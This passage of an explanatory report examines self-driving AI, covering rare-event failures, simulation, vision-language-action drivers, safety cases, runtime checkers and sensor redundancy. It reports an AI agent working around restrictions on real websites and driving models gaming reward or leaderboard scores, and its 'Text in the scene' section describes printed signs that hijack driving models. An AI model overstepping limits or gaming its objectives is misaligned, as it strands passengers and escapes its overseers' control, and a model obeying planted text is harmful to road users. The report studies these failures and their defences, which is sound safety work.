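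### Rare events and unfamiliar objects

A model's average score is weak evidence of how it handles situations it has rarely encountered. Agarwal presents General Motors' design as a solution for 99% of everyday driving and leaves the rest, which engineers call the long tail, to separate research. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset from Waymo, contains 4,021 short recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving.

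An average success rate can hide failures in rare situations. Suppose a model drives 100,000 stretches of road, 30 of which contain something strange. If it fails on one in 10,000 ordinary stretches and half of the strange ones, it fails on about 10 ordinary stretches and 15 strange ones. Its overall success rate is 99.975%, even though most of its failures occur on the 0.03% of stretches that contain something strange.

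*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured the effect with 100 pairs of short simulated routes. Within each pair, the road and traffic stayed the same and only one thing changed, such as an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian. The success rates of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8% on the altered routes. A rule-based program with direct access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of those routes, so nearly all were drivable.

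One unusual test put a wall across the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models went from near-perfect scores to zero. Several treated the picture as a continuation of the road. One of the four had lidar, which should detect a wall regardless of what is printed on it, but it also hit the wall.

The models often failed even when they had detected the obstacle. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, the score fell most, by 69.5%, for the model that received the exact position of every object. In one run, the lidar model correctly detected a vehicle across its path and still planned to drive at full speed. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised patterns from the simulator instead of learning the general idea of an obstacle, a problem that better sensors alone would not fix.

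The researchers do not claim that these results carry over directly to real roads. Their models trained on simulated scenes far less varied than what a large fleet records. But a real fleet will also eventually encounter objects missing from its training data, as Cruise's did with the articulated bus.

### Simulation and its limits

Some events, such as a mattress falling off a truck, are too rare for developers to learn from on real roads, so they create them in simulation. The simplest method replays a recorded drive, but the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the AI does. In a closed-loop simulation, the other cars react to the AI. If it brakes for a car that cuts in, the car behind brakes too, and developers can see what happens next.

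Newer simulators use a world model, a network that generates what the sensors would record as the car drives. Waymo (2026) describes one built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which was trained on a large and varied set of videos. Engineers can use it to generate camera and lidar data for scenes with a tornado, an elephant or a truck facing the wrong way. They can also rerun a real drive with a different decision, to see whether a car that gave way could safely have gone. Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) reports that Baidu's Apollo World can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, which Baidu equates to about three years of testing by one car.

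Whether the simulated world behaves like the real one matters more than the distance driven in it. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training from the Perspectives of Data* (2026) warns that generated data drift from real behaviour unless they are carefully calibrated. Calibration is hardest for the rarest events, because developers have few real recordings to compare them with. Waymo, for example, can check its simulated rain against real rain, but it probably has very little lidar data for checking a simulated elephant. Long scenes are also difficult, because the simulation's quality is harder to keep stable over time.

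Training and testing in simulation can also favor models that suit the simulator. In the study by Gao and colleagues, five models were each tested in a simulator that their developers had used for training or reported results, and in two others. They passed an average of 64% of turns in the familiar simulator and 36% in the other two. If driving skill transfers this poorly between simulators, a high score in simulation needs checking on the road. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions after reinforcement learning in a learned world, but that comparison also took place in simulation.

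Waymo maintains that no amount of simulation or supervised driving replaces miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo benefits from this argument because it has more of those miles than its rivals. But the turn results support at least part of it, since a model faces situations caused by its own driving only when it is allowed to drive.

### Whether more data and larger models help

The most detailed public measurements come from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of different sizes on 447,000 hours of human driving. Given a description of the scene rather than raw images, the models predicted how vehicles and people would move. Prediction error fell steadily as training used more computing power. The results imply that the best way to use ten times as much computing power is to make the model about 4.3 times as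 large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples.

The models also drove better. Baniodeh and colleagues adapted them to steer a car in closed-loop simulation, and the number of failed scenarios fell as training compute rose. The curve that fitted best had this form:

Failures = a × C^(−b) + K

C is the computing power, a and b are positive constants, and K is the part that more computing power does not reduce. Suppose the first term starts at 90 failures and halves with every tenfold increase in computing power, while K is 10. The total falls from 100 to 55 after one tenfold increase and to 32.5 after two, but it can never fall below 10.

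Baniodeh and colleagues do not know whether the floor reflects true unpredictability in traffic or just the limited data and the simplified description of the scene. They also caution that their experiments cover too small a range of computing power to establish a law for driving failures.

Baniodeh and colleagues' result is good evidence that larger models and more data improve driving overall, but weaker evidence about rare crashes. A scenario counted as a failure if the AI caused a collision or if it travelled much farther or much less far than the human driver had. Some of the improvement may therefore come from matching the human's progress more closely, not from avoiding collisions. The training data covered 5.6 million miles, in which an event that happens once in a million miles would appear about six times. They note that dull driving, such as going straight, dominates the data.

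Adding more of the same data is a slow way to collect rare cases, since doubling the miles only turns six examples into twelve. Choosing what to add works better. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios improved a driving model more than adding random ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who have built an AI tool at Mobileye to search for situations in which the driving fails, make a similar case in *Driving The Long Tail* (2026). They consider scaling useful but too slow to reach very low error rates in rare, dangerous situations. Mobileye has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Waymo's measurements don't contradict it, because they didn't include a separate measure of rare failures.

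## A general-purpose AI as the driver

One way to prepare a driving AI for rare events is to give it knowledge from outside driving. If a model is trained only on driving, its training data may not include a mattress falling off a truck, but a model also trained on text and pictures may be able to predict how the mattress will slide. Developers build such a driver as a vision-language-action model, which adapts a general model of images and text to driving and can reason in words before it acts. It can read a handwritten detour sign, follow a passenger's request and explain why it slowed down. These abilities also introduce kinds of failure that a narrower driving AI doesn't have.

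### From images to words to a path

The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) promotes its Alpamayo models as a way to bring "humanlike judgment" to rare situations. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), an NVIDIA paper, explains how an early version works. Suppose the car is approaching the stalled truck described in the first section. The model receives recent images from two forward cameras and a record of the car's own movement. It cuts the images into small patches and converts them into tokens, the units of data that a language model processes. Words and parts of words are also tokens, so the model can process images and text together.

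The language model then generates a short text that gives a decision and its cause, such as "slow down because a stopped truck blocks the lane". A second, smaller network uses the language model's internal state, including this text, to produce a path. It starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values for about the next six seconds. Simple equations of motion turn these values into positions for the car to follow, and the cycle starts again with new images.

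NVIDIA's data came from 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. To teach the model to give reasons, the company added explanations to 700,000 video clips. Human annotators wrote some of them, and models such as GPT-5 wrote the others. The causes given had to come from the two seconds before each decision, so that no explanation relied on later events. The explanations are still reconstructions, because the drivers did not record why they braked.

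*SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller model from the British company Wayve and the University of Tübingen. The model uses a single front camera and accepts plain-language instructions, such as "turn left". It first generates a comment on what the car should do and why, then one set of points for the route and another for the speed. It learned to drive in the CARLA simulator by imitating a rule-based program.

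### What the words add to the driving

NVIDIA compared its reasoning model with a version that outputs only a path. Each generated six paths for difficult recorded scenes, and NVIDIA measured how far the closest one was from the path the human driver took. The average gap was 0.87 metres with reasoning and 0.99 without, an improvement of about 12%. The improvement was about 5% in more ordinary scenes, where reasoning should matter less. However, a car can follow only one path, and this measure doesn't account for which of the six it would choose. In another test, the path the model rated most likely was about two metres from the human's.

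*Alpamayo-R1* also reports results from 75 difficult simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. The car left the road in 11% of them with reasoning and 17% without. It came too close to another road user in 3% with reasoning and 4% without, a difference of about one scene and well within the margin of error. Reasoning raised the average distance between incidents from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres. But when NVIDIA excluded close encounters that were not the AI's fault, the average was almost the same with reasoning (0.87 kilometres) as without it (0.86). NVIDIA also drove a test car through city streets without intervention, which shows that the model can run in a real car but not how often it fails.

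SimLingo gained even less from language. On 220 short simulated routes it scored 85.07 out of 100, while a smaller driving model with no language ability scored 85.94. When Renz and colleagues turned off SimLingo's verbal commentary, its score fell by less than a point, which was not statistically significant. They suspect the model needs training data designed for reasoning. Reasoning in words may help in difficult scenes, but the measured benefit so far is modest and comes mostly from simulation.

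### Thinking at 80 feet a second

Reasoning in words delays the car's plan. On a workstation graphics processor, Alpamayo-R1 takes 29 milliseconds to produce a plan without reasoning and 99 milliseconds when it first generates 40 tokens of text. At 55 miles an hour, the car travels less than six feet in the extra 70 milliseconds, which would rarely decide whether it hits the truck. But *Alpamayo-R1* gives 100 milliseconds as the typical limit for real-time driving, which leaves almost no time for a longer text. At the same rate, 400 tokens would take 700 milliseconds. The car would travel 56 feet in that time, and it would have used most of the one second it has to start braking.

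A car could save time by reasoning only in difficult moments, which NVIDIA leaves to future work. But it would need a quick way to recognise those moments. If the AI doesn't detect a truck, for example, nothing prompts it to reason about it.

### Reasons that do not match the driving

A driving model can describe a red light correctly and accelerate anyway. NVIDIA measured such mismatches by comparing the manoeuvre a model described with the path it planned. After the model had learned from the labelled clips, the two matched in 62% of cases. In one scene the model wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then move off, but the path it planned stopped halfway and never resumed.

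NVIDIA then rewarded the model for better explanations, as graded by another AI. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement between the explanations and the planned paths fell to 53%. The planned paths also moved slightly further from the human driver's, although close encounters became less common. When NVIDIA also rewarded agreement, agreement rose to 85%. With a further reward for safety, agreement was 83% and close encounters fell from 6.2% to 3.7%.

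The 62% may exaggerate the problem, because the test counted uninterpretable text as a mismatch. But even perfect agreement would not prove that the stated reason produced the action. The text might mention a pedestrian when the brake lights of the car ahead determined the path. The car would slow down correctly this time, but might not when there is a pedestrian but no car ahead. An engineer who trusted the explanation would look for the fault in the wrong place, which weakens one of the main arguments for a driver that explains itself.

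### Text in the scene

A general model can read any text in view, including text that has no authority over traffic. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues used misleading signs to redirect several AI systems, including a driving model and a real robotic vehicle. They did not hack any software (UC Santa Cruz, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, 2026). The signs worked in 81.8% of attempts on self-driving systems (Landes, *Researchers Show Self-Driving Cars Can Be Tricked by a Simple Printed Sign*). Printed signs also worked in real conditions and in several languages, according to The Decoder.

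That rate doesn't apply to today's robotaxis. The Drive's *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked* reports that the team used simulations and a miniature robotic car with a research model called DriveLM. A commercial robotaxi also has detailed maps and other sensors, which may contradict a false sign. Still, the result shows that an attacker can exploit a model's ability to read without any access to the computer it runs on.

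Ignoring all text would be dangerous too. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sign that reads "TURN RIGHT". It may direct cars around a roadblock, lead them off a cliff, or belong to a car park. The words are the same in each case, so the model has to judge from the surroundings whether to obey. Chang and colleagues tested seven general models on tasks that included robotics and image editing. Some rarely acted on text in the scene, while models with better spatial perception were more likely to follow harmful text than helpful warnings.

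Six existing defences blocked too many useful signs. Chang and colleagues built a defence that separates perception from decision-making and judges how far to trust each visual cue. It preserved more than 95% of the helpful cues and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. This is a large improvement, but the 3% is a share of test cases, not the share of passing cars that a given sign would fool. Cars in a fleet share software, so a sign that fools one may fool most of those behind it until someone removes it.

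### Meeting the objective in the wrong way

The flawed rewards in the previous section came from research on narrower models, but a vision-language-action model can have the same problem. CARLA's public leaderboard multiplies the percentage of a route that the car completes by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for a collision with another vehicle. A car that drives half the route without an offence and then stops gets 50 points. If it continues to the destination but hits two vehicles, it gets 100 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 36.

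Renz and colleagues recognised this and programmed the language-free version of their model to stop after a set distance. It led the leaderboard with 6.87 points, though on average it completed only about 18% of each route. They disclosed the early stopping and criticised the scoring. The engineers found this loophole themselves, but an AI trained to maximise the same score could learn to strand its passengers partway through a difficult trip. NVIDIA's experiment with explanations is a milder case in which the training itself went wrong. The reward was meant to improve the reasoning behind the driving, but the explanations got better grades while matching the driving less often.

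### Access beyond the car

*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) lists compromised cloud services, entertainment systems, navigation apps and voice commands as ways harmful instructions can reach a car that accepts language. In its tests, even a short irrelevant instruction could override both the camera images and the model's reasoning. Researchers observed this failure, like the others so far, in driving models, though mostly in simulation or on research vehicles.

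The risk that a driving AI might misuse its access to outside systems is more speculative, because the evidence comes from AI agents that work on computers. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. A driving model that can output only a path has no access to websites, but the comparison becomes relevant if a company also lets the model book charging, unlock doors, message other cars or change its own settings. A model told to arrive on time could then respond to a locked gate in ways other than waiting, including some that its developers may not have considered.

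### Whether driving needs general intelligence

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an AI with all of a person's abilities should be able to drive, so if self-driving cars were decades away, general AI was at least as far off. He relied on an estimate by Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, that driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years to spread across the roads. Brooks corrected readers who thought he was claiming that a car needs general intelligence to drive, though he was less certain about Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere. He thought unusual cases were delaying deployment, and that good average performance was a poor guide to how a car would handle them.

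*Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* (kraemahz, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether a car needs general intelligence to handle certain events as well as a person does. For example, people might box the car in, throw paint at its cameras or pose as road workers to rob it, or the road might collapse into a sinkhole. One reply doubted that people handle such events well, and recommended building cars to follow what drivers do rather than the letter of the law. Another argued that a car needs to make only the kind of decisions that people make within a few seconds.

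One participant in the same discussion offered a good test case from Karachi. According to the participant, drivers waiting at a red light on a quiet road pull away if a motorcycle tries to stop beside them, because the rider may be a robber. A developer who knows this custom can train a narrow driving AI to recognise the situation. If the developer doesn't know a custom, general understanding would help, because the model might work out why the other drivers were leaving.

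When Brooks wrote, he knew of no service on public roads that ran without a safety person aboard. Waymo has since driven more than 200 million miles without one, and its cars crash less often than human drivers. This is strong evidence that an AI can drive in a city, within set operating conditions, without being able to do everything a person can. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of Level 5, because Waymo chooses where its cars drive and has people available to advise them. The rate at which the cars need that advice would show how much they still rely on human judgment, but American operators have refused to disclose it.

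### How much ability and access to give the driver

Security engineers recommend giving a program no more access than its task requires, a principle known as least privilege. This suggests that a driving AI should be able to do little except drive. The opposing argument is that developers cannot anticipate every rare event, so the driver needs broad knowledge to handle the ones they missed.

In NVIDIA's latest results, a much larger model brought little measurable improvement in driving. Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), more than three times as many as its predecessor. According to NVIDIA, the average gap between the model's best path and the human's on difficult scenes fell by five millimetres, from 0.916 to 0.911 metres. Its simulator score rose from 1.37 to 1.50, but the margins of error overlap. The larger model improved more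 at answering questions about driving scenes, where its score rose from 74.2 to 79.2.

The general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 on a test of reasoning about rare driving situations, while NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433. This result conflicts with NVIDIA's claim that its model ranks first on every driving benchmark the company evaluated, and it suggests that knowledge from outside driving helps a model understand unusual scenes. However, the test measured reasoning, and a model that explains a scene well may still plan a poor path through it.

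As a compromise, NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* recommends using the large model as an "offline teacher", which labels difficult recordings and helps train smaller models for the car. The car then gets some of the teacher's knowledge without its size or delay. The crucial question is how much of the teacher's skill in rare situations a smaller model keeps, and the scores above measure only the teacher. A smaller model may also copy the teacher's mistakes.

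The two arguments conflict less if we consider the AI's abilities separately from its access. The AI needs broad knowledge to understand that a motorcycle may carry a robber, but it needs only steering, brakes and power to respond. It also needs a map, a route and a way to call for help. It doesn't need to browse the web, send messages in the owner's name or rewrite its own software. If a road closes, the company can send the location in a fixed format instead of giving the model a web page to interpret. Limiting access in this way barely reduces the AI's ability to handle the rare events described here, and it removes several routes for attack.

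Limiting what the model can understand is harder to justify. A car that cannot read a handwritten "bridge out" sign cannot be fooled by a fake one, but it may drive onto a broken bridge. Broad understanding is still justified only if it improves driving, which the results for SimLingo do not yet show. Restrictions on access also leave the model in control of the steering, so they do not stop it from planning a dangerous path.

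### A safety case for SimLingo

A driver that accepts instructions must also refuse some of them. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo around this problem. They listed five functions, such as interpreting the camera image and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, including overtaking, reversing and crossing an intersection. They then considered what would happen in each situation if a function failed, and rated how severe, likely and controllable the danger was. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it.

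Hazard analysis normally covers only dangerous events. Yu and colleagues also included safe instructions and their expected results, because a car that refused every request would never reach its destination. Whether an instruction is safe depends on the situation. "Turn left" may be safe at one moment and cause a collision a few seconds later.

The safety case starts from the claim that SimLingo is safe enough to use, assuming it drives in the CARLA simulator with a camera as its sensor. Yu and colleagues divide this into smaller claims, including that the model rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. They then divide those by situation until each claim is narrow enough to support with a test result or other evidence. They also turn the two claims about instructions into templates that developers of other driving models can reuse.

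The structure makes gaps in the evidence easier to find, and the evidence for SimLingo has several. Renz and colleagues report that the model followed 73% of test instructions, but they tested it in a mode that tells it to comply even with a request to hit an object, so the figure doesn't measure how often it refuses. SimLingo also completed only 67% of its short simulated routes without an offence, which is poor support for the main claim. One of the nine situations is a U-turn, but the model couldn't make one when Renz and colleagues asked it to, because its training had not included any.

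Yu and colleagues leave to future work how to handle ambiguous or hostile language, conflicting sensor information and uncertainty. Misleading signs are one source of such language, and a car with one camera has no other sensor to check them against. A safety case for a real car would need measured refusal rates, tests with misleading text, and evidence from the roads where the car will drive.

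## Independent technical checks on the driving AI

If a driving AI plans a path into a stalled truck, an independent check can block that path without help from a person. Limits on the AI's access do not prevent this kind of error. How much safer the check makes the car depends on how many of the AI's actual errors it catches and what the car does after it catches one.

### The Simplex pattern

Engineers call the usual arrangement the Simplex pattern. A complex controller, here the driving AI, proposes a path. A much simpler checker tests the path against a few rules, such as keeping enough distance to stop. The car follows the path if it passes; otherwise, a simple fallback controller takes over and brings the car to a safe stop.

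Suppose the AI approaches the stalled truck at 55 miles an hour and plans to keep going. The checker calculates that following this plan would leave the car unable to stop in time, so it blocks the plan and switches to the fallback, which brakes in the lane. The fallback cannot find a way round the truck or finish the journey. Because it only has to stop the car, engineers can test it far more thoroughly than they can test the AI.

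The checker has to act while the fallback can still succeed. On the wet road in the example, the car needs about 220 feet to stop once it starts braking. A checker that acts only when the truck is 200 feet away is too late, even though it correctly detects the danger. One that acts much earlier will sometimes override an AI that was about to change lanes safely.

Waymo and Mobileye have both described designs with parts of this pattern. Waymo's validation layer can check the AI's path, but only against the driving system's own description of the road. If that description omits the truck, a path through the truck may pass the check.

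Mobileye's design also separates the sensing systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, describe cameras that cover every direction, a detailed map built from what other cars' cameras detect, and a complementary radar and lidar system. They want these subsystems developed independently, using different technologies, so that one can detect what another misses.

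### Duplicate brakes, steering, power and computers

A checker can brake the car only if the brakes respond. In an ordinary car, the driver can still press the pedal when the electronics fail. A driverless car has nobody to do that, so it needs a second way to brake and steer, a second power supply and a second computer. These backups have to work long enough to bring the car to a safe stop.

They also need a way to detect that the main part has failed. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a system for an industrial robot. Two computers run in parallel and exchange a regular signal called a heartbeat. If one stops sending it, the other maintains the protection while the first restarts. A car could use the same method, but the design assumes that only one computer fails at a time. If both run the same faulty software, they may fail together.

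Carmakers follow different standards for faults and for inadequate designs. ISO 26262 covers hardware failures, such as a broken camera wire, and software bugs. Engineers assess each hazard and assign it a safety level, which determines how rigorously they must design and test the parts involved. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation, such as a working camera whose software fails to recognise a dark truck in the rain. A second copy of the same camera and software would make up for the broken wire but would probably miss the truck too.

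ISO 26262 also gives companies a reason to claim that their subsystems are independent. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can split a strict safety requirement between independent subsystems, each of which then has to meet a less strict requirement. The paper proposes applying this to a large driving model by giving each type of sensor its own input network. If the camera fails, the lidar network still supplies information. But all the input networks feed one shared network, where a single error can affect everything. The paper presents a concept without test results and leaves checking the independence to future work.

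### A formula for following distance

The best-known set of rules for a checker is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced in the 2017 paper. They start from five common-sense rules:

- do not hit someone from behind
- do not cut in recklessly
- do not take the right of way if others don't give it
- be careful where visibility is limited
- avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another

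According to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, the last rule applies even if the car has to break a rule about lane lines.

The paper turns these rules into mathematics. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is:

d = v_r × p + a × p²/2 + (v_r + a × p)²/(2 × b_min) − v_f²/(2 × b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The symbols mean:

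- v_r: the speed of the rear car
- v_f: the speed of the front car
- p: the rear car's response time
- a: the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_min: the least braking the rear car will then apply
- b_max: the hardest the front car might brake

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

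Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second, or about 56 miles an hour. The response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared, b_min is 4 and b_max is 8. The safe distance is then 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1, or about 58 metres. At that speed, the rear car covers 58 metres in 2.3 seconds.

If the gap becomes too short, the rear car has the response time p to react. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents a collision starts just before the gap became unsafe, when it was still long enough for the required braking to stop the car in time. The same argument applies each time a safe gap becomes unsafe again. The rear car therefore never hits the front car, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max.

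Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the rules to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden objects, and prove that no collisions can occur if all road users comply. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* further claims that a car that applies the rules to any driving software "will never cause an accident".

The rules suit a checker because they restrict the car's movements regardless of how the AI chose them. The checker can calculate a limit on the car's acceleration for each nearby vehicle and apply the strictest. With the values above, a car at 55 miles an hour needs about 310 feet between itself and a stationary vehicle. The stalled truck becomes visible at 300 feet, so the checker would require braking as soon as it detected the truck.

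### What the guarantee assumes

The formula needs the gap and the speeds of both vehicles. If the sensors miss the truck, the checker has nothing to put into the formula and allows the car to continue. The proof covers the decision to brake, but not the perception that decision depends on.

The braking values can also be wrong. Suppose the rear car in the example has worn tyres and can brake at only 3 metres per second squared instead of 4. In the worst case the formula allows for, the rear car hits the front car at 13 metres per second, or about 29 miles an hour. A collision can also happen if the front car brakes harder than the assumed 8 metres per second squared, and the rear car has no way to measure how good the front car's brakes are.

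More cautious values make the car harder to use in traffic. If the rear car assumes that the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance rises from 58 to 97 metres. On a busy highway, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long, and the car would have to slow down each time. If it instead assumes that both cars brake at 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 16 metres, about a sixth of the 97 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the values.

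The rules also exclude some dangers because guarding against them would make normal driving impossible. A following car may assume that the car ahead has kept a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. Suppose the AI follows another car towards the stalled truck, and that car swerves away at the last moment. The AI must brake or swerve too if it can. If it can't and hits the truck, it is not responsible under the rules. The driver who swerved broke the rules but wasn't in the collision. This may be a reasonable way to assign blame, but it doesn't make the AI's passengers safer.

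### Formal proof and the real road

A computer can check the mathematics. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof, built with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that the car-following rule prevents collisions. The researchers then converted the model into Python in a way that preserved the proof, and tested the code in simulation. These steps greatly reduce the risk of a mistake in the reasoning or in its translation into code. The proof covers only motion along the lane.

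David Manheim's *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* (2024), a post on LessWrong, argues that engineers could build a safety guarantee for a whole car piece by piece. They would start with a small operating system core that they can prove free of certain software errors, and add measured failure rates for the sensors. Code that follows the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) would then block any command from the driving AI that broke them, so the AI would not need to be proven safe.

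A commenter named Oliver objected that this treated a proof about a simplified world as a proof about roads. He said the road might be more slippery than the car estimates, the software might misread the layout even if every sensor works, and pedestrians don't follow RSS. Manheim replied that the paper does cover pedestrians and requires cars to be careful around them. But he revised his claim that such cars would "have" accidents only if their sensors were wrong, changing "have" to "cause" and adding exceptions for illegal acts and freak events.

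The change from "have" to "cause" weakens the guarantee considerably. Another commenter asked who causes a crash on an icy road that the city could have salted. The commenter also noted that Mobileye hopes for a safety seal that would protect carmakers from what it considers unwarranted liability. A narrow definition of blame would help protect carmakers in this way even if it prevented few injuries.

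The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich objected that a car can act cautiously when it is uncertain only if it can tell that it is uncertain, and no method guarantees this for objects unlike any it has encountered. He concluded that safety in an open world cannot be proved. Manheim agreed in general but did not accept this as an objection to his narrower claim. At Dietterich's suggestion, he added "modulo assumptions" to the title. Dietterich also warned that budget cuts and staff turnover can make a system less safe after launch, which no proof about the original design would prevent.

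Another reply questioned whether the checker could work at all, on the grounds that it would either restrict the AI so much that the car drove badly or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim answered that many of the rules need only a limit on speed, which is easy to check. He seems right about following distance, but the evasive manoeuvres in the fifth rule are much harder to check. He acknowledged this, though he considers those manoeuvres unnecessary for a guarantee about blame.

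Steve Omohundro, who supports formal proof, pointed out that attackers could use self-driving cars to block roads or deliver explosives. Checking that a car keeps a safe following distance would not prevent either.

Some researchers are trying to extend proof to perception. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a method for proving that the uncertainty in a neural network's output stays within set limits. The method gives a statistical guarantee of the extent to which a given network stays within them. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada has tested it on landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. Dietterich's objection still applies if the car encounters something the test data did not represent.

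### How much a second channel adds

If perception cannot be proved correct, a second sensing channel might catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose each channel misses 1 hazard in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same hazard in 1 case in 100 million. But if 5% of each channel's failures are shared, perhaps because both depend on the same outdated map, they fail together in 5% of 1 in 10,000 cases, or 1 in 200,000, which is 500 times as often. Fixing the other 95% of failures would barely change this rate.

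Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use independence to reduce the amount of testing. They propose three sensing subsystems and a majority vote, so that at least two have to be wrong for the car to make a dangerous mistake. The chance of a missed danger or a false alarm is then at most:

6 × c × p²

Here p is the highest chance that one subsystem makes either kind of mistake, and c measures how far the failures depart from independence, with c equal to 1 if they are independent. With one mistake of each kind per 100,000 hours, the result is 0.6 per billion hours, which meets the paper's target of one per billion. The company could then test each subsystem for roughly 100,000 hours instead of testing the whole system for a billion.

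However, c can be very large. If each pair of subsystems shares 5% of its failures, c is 5,000 and the bound rises to 3 mistakes per million hours, or 3,000 times the target. The shorter test could not rule this out, because in 100,000 hours each subsystem would make only about one mistake of each kind. The company would need other evidence that the subsystems fail separately.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that different sensors fail in different ways. In bad weather, for example, they expect a camera to miss objects and lidar to report objects that aren't there. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, compared a camera-only detector with a lidar-only one on 187,544 labelled objects from real roads. Their results show how often the detectors missed the same object:

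| Distance from the car | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

Within 10 metres, the camera and lidar detectors both missed the same object 1.8 times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. Lidar found 84% of all objects at that distance, but only 72% of those the camera missed. The 72% is the better measure of lidar as a backup, and it is still a large benefit. The miss rates are weak evidence about commercial cars, because Cao and colleagues used research detectors and counted every labelled object, including distant and partly hidden ones.

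Two neural networks that use the same kind of sensor may share more of their errors than two that use different kinds. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained image classifiers with different data, designs and starting values. The errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation of about 0.60, where 1 means that the networks always fail together. If two channels that each fail in 1 of 10,000 cases had this correlation, they would share about 60% of their failures and fail together about 6,000 times as often as independent channels.

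That calculation probably shouldn't be applied directly to cars, because the experiments used small sets of simple images rather than road scenes. But they show that networks trained on separate data can still make correlated errors. Gottschalk and colleagues could train networks to have uncorrelated errors, but this made each network less accurate. Giving each network a different view of the same object reduced the correlation more efficiently, though not enough to cut testing as much as independent errors would allow.

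Separately written programs can also fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write 48 working versions of a program from one specification, then ran them on a million test inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Two teams writing driving software could make the same mistake if they work from the same unclear rule.

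Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues combined the versions in groups of three and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups had no failures. A company can therefore benefit from a second or third channel without proving independence, as long as it doesn't multiply the channels' failure rates as if they were independent.

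Voting rules also have limits. A car that brakes whenever any channel detects an obstacle misses fewer obstacles but has more false alarms than one that requires all channels to agree. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) shows that no voting rule can correct an error that every detector makes. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that software can freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines the channels. Extra sensors don't help if they all send their data through the same faulty software.

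### When the safe manoeuvre causes the injury

A checker can correctly detect a problem and still cause harm if the fallback is wrong for the situation. On October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from the reports of an investigation Cruise commissioned.

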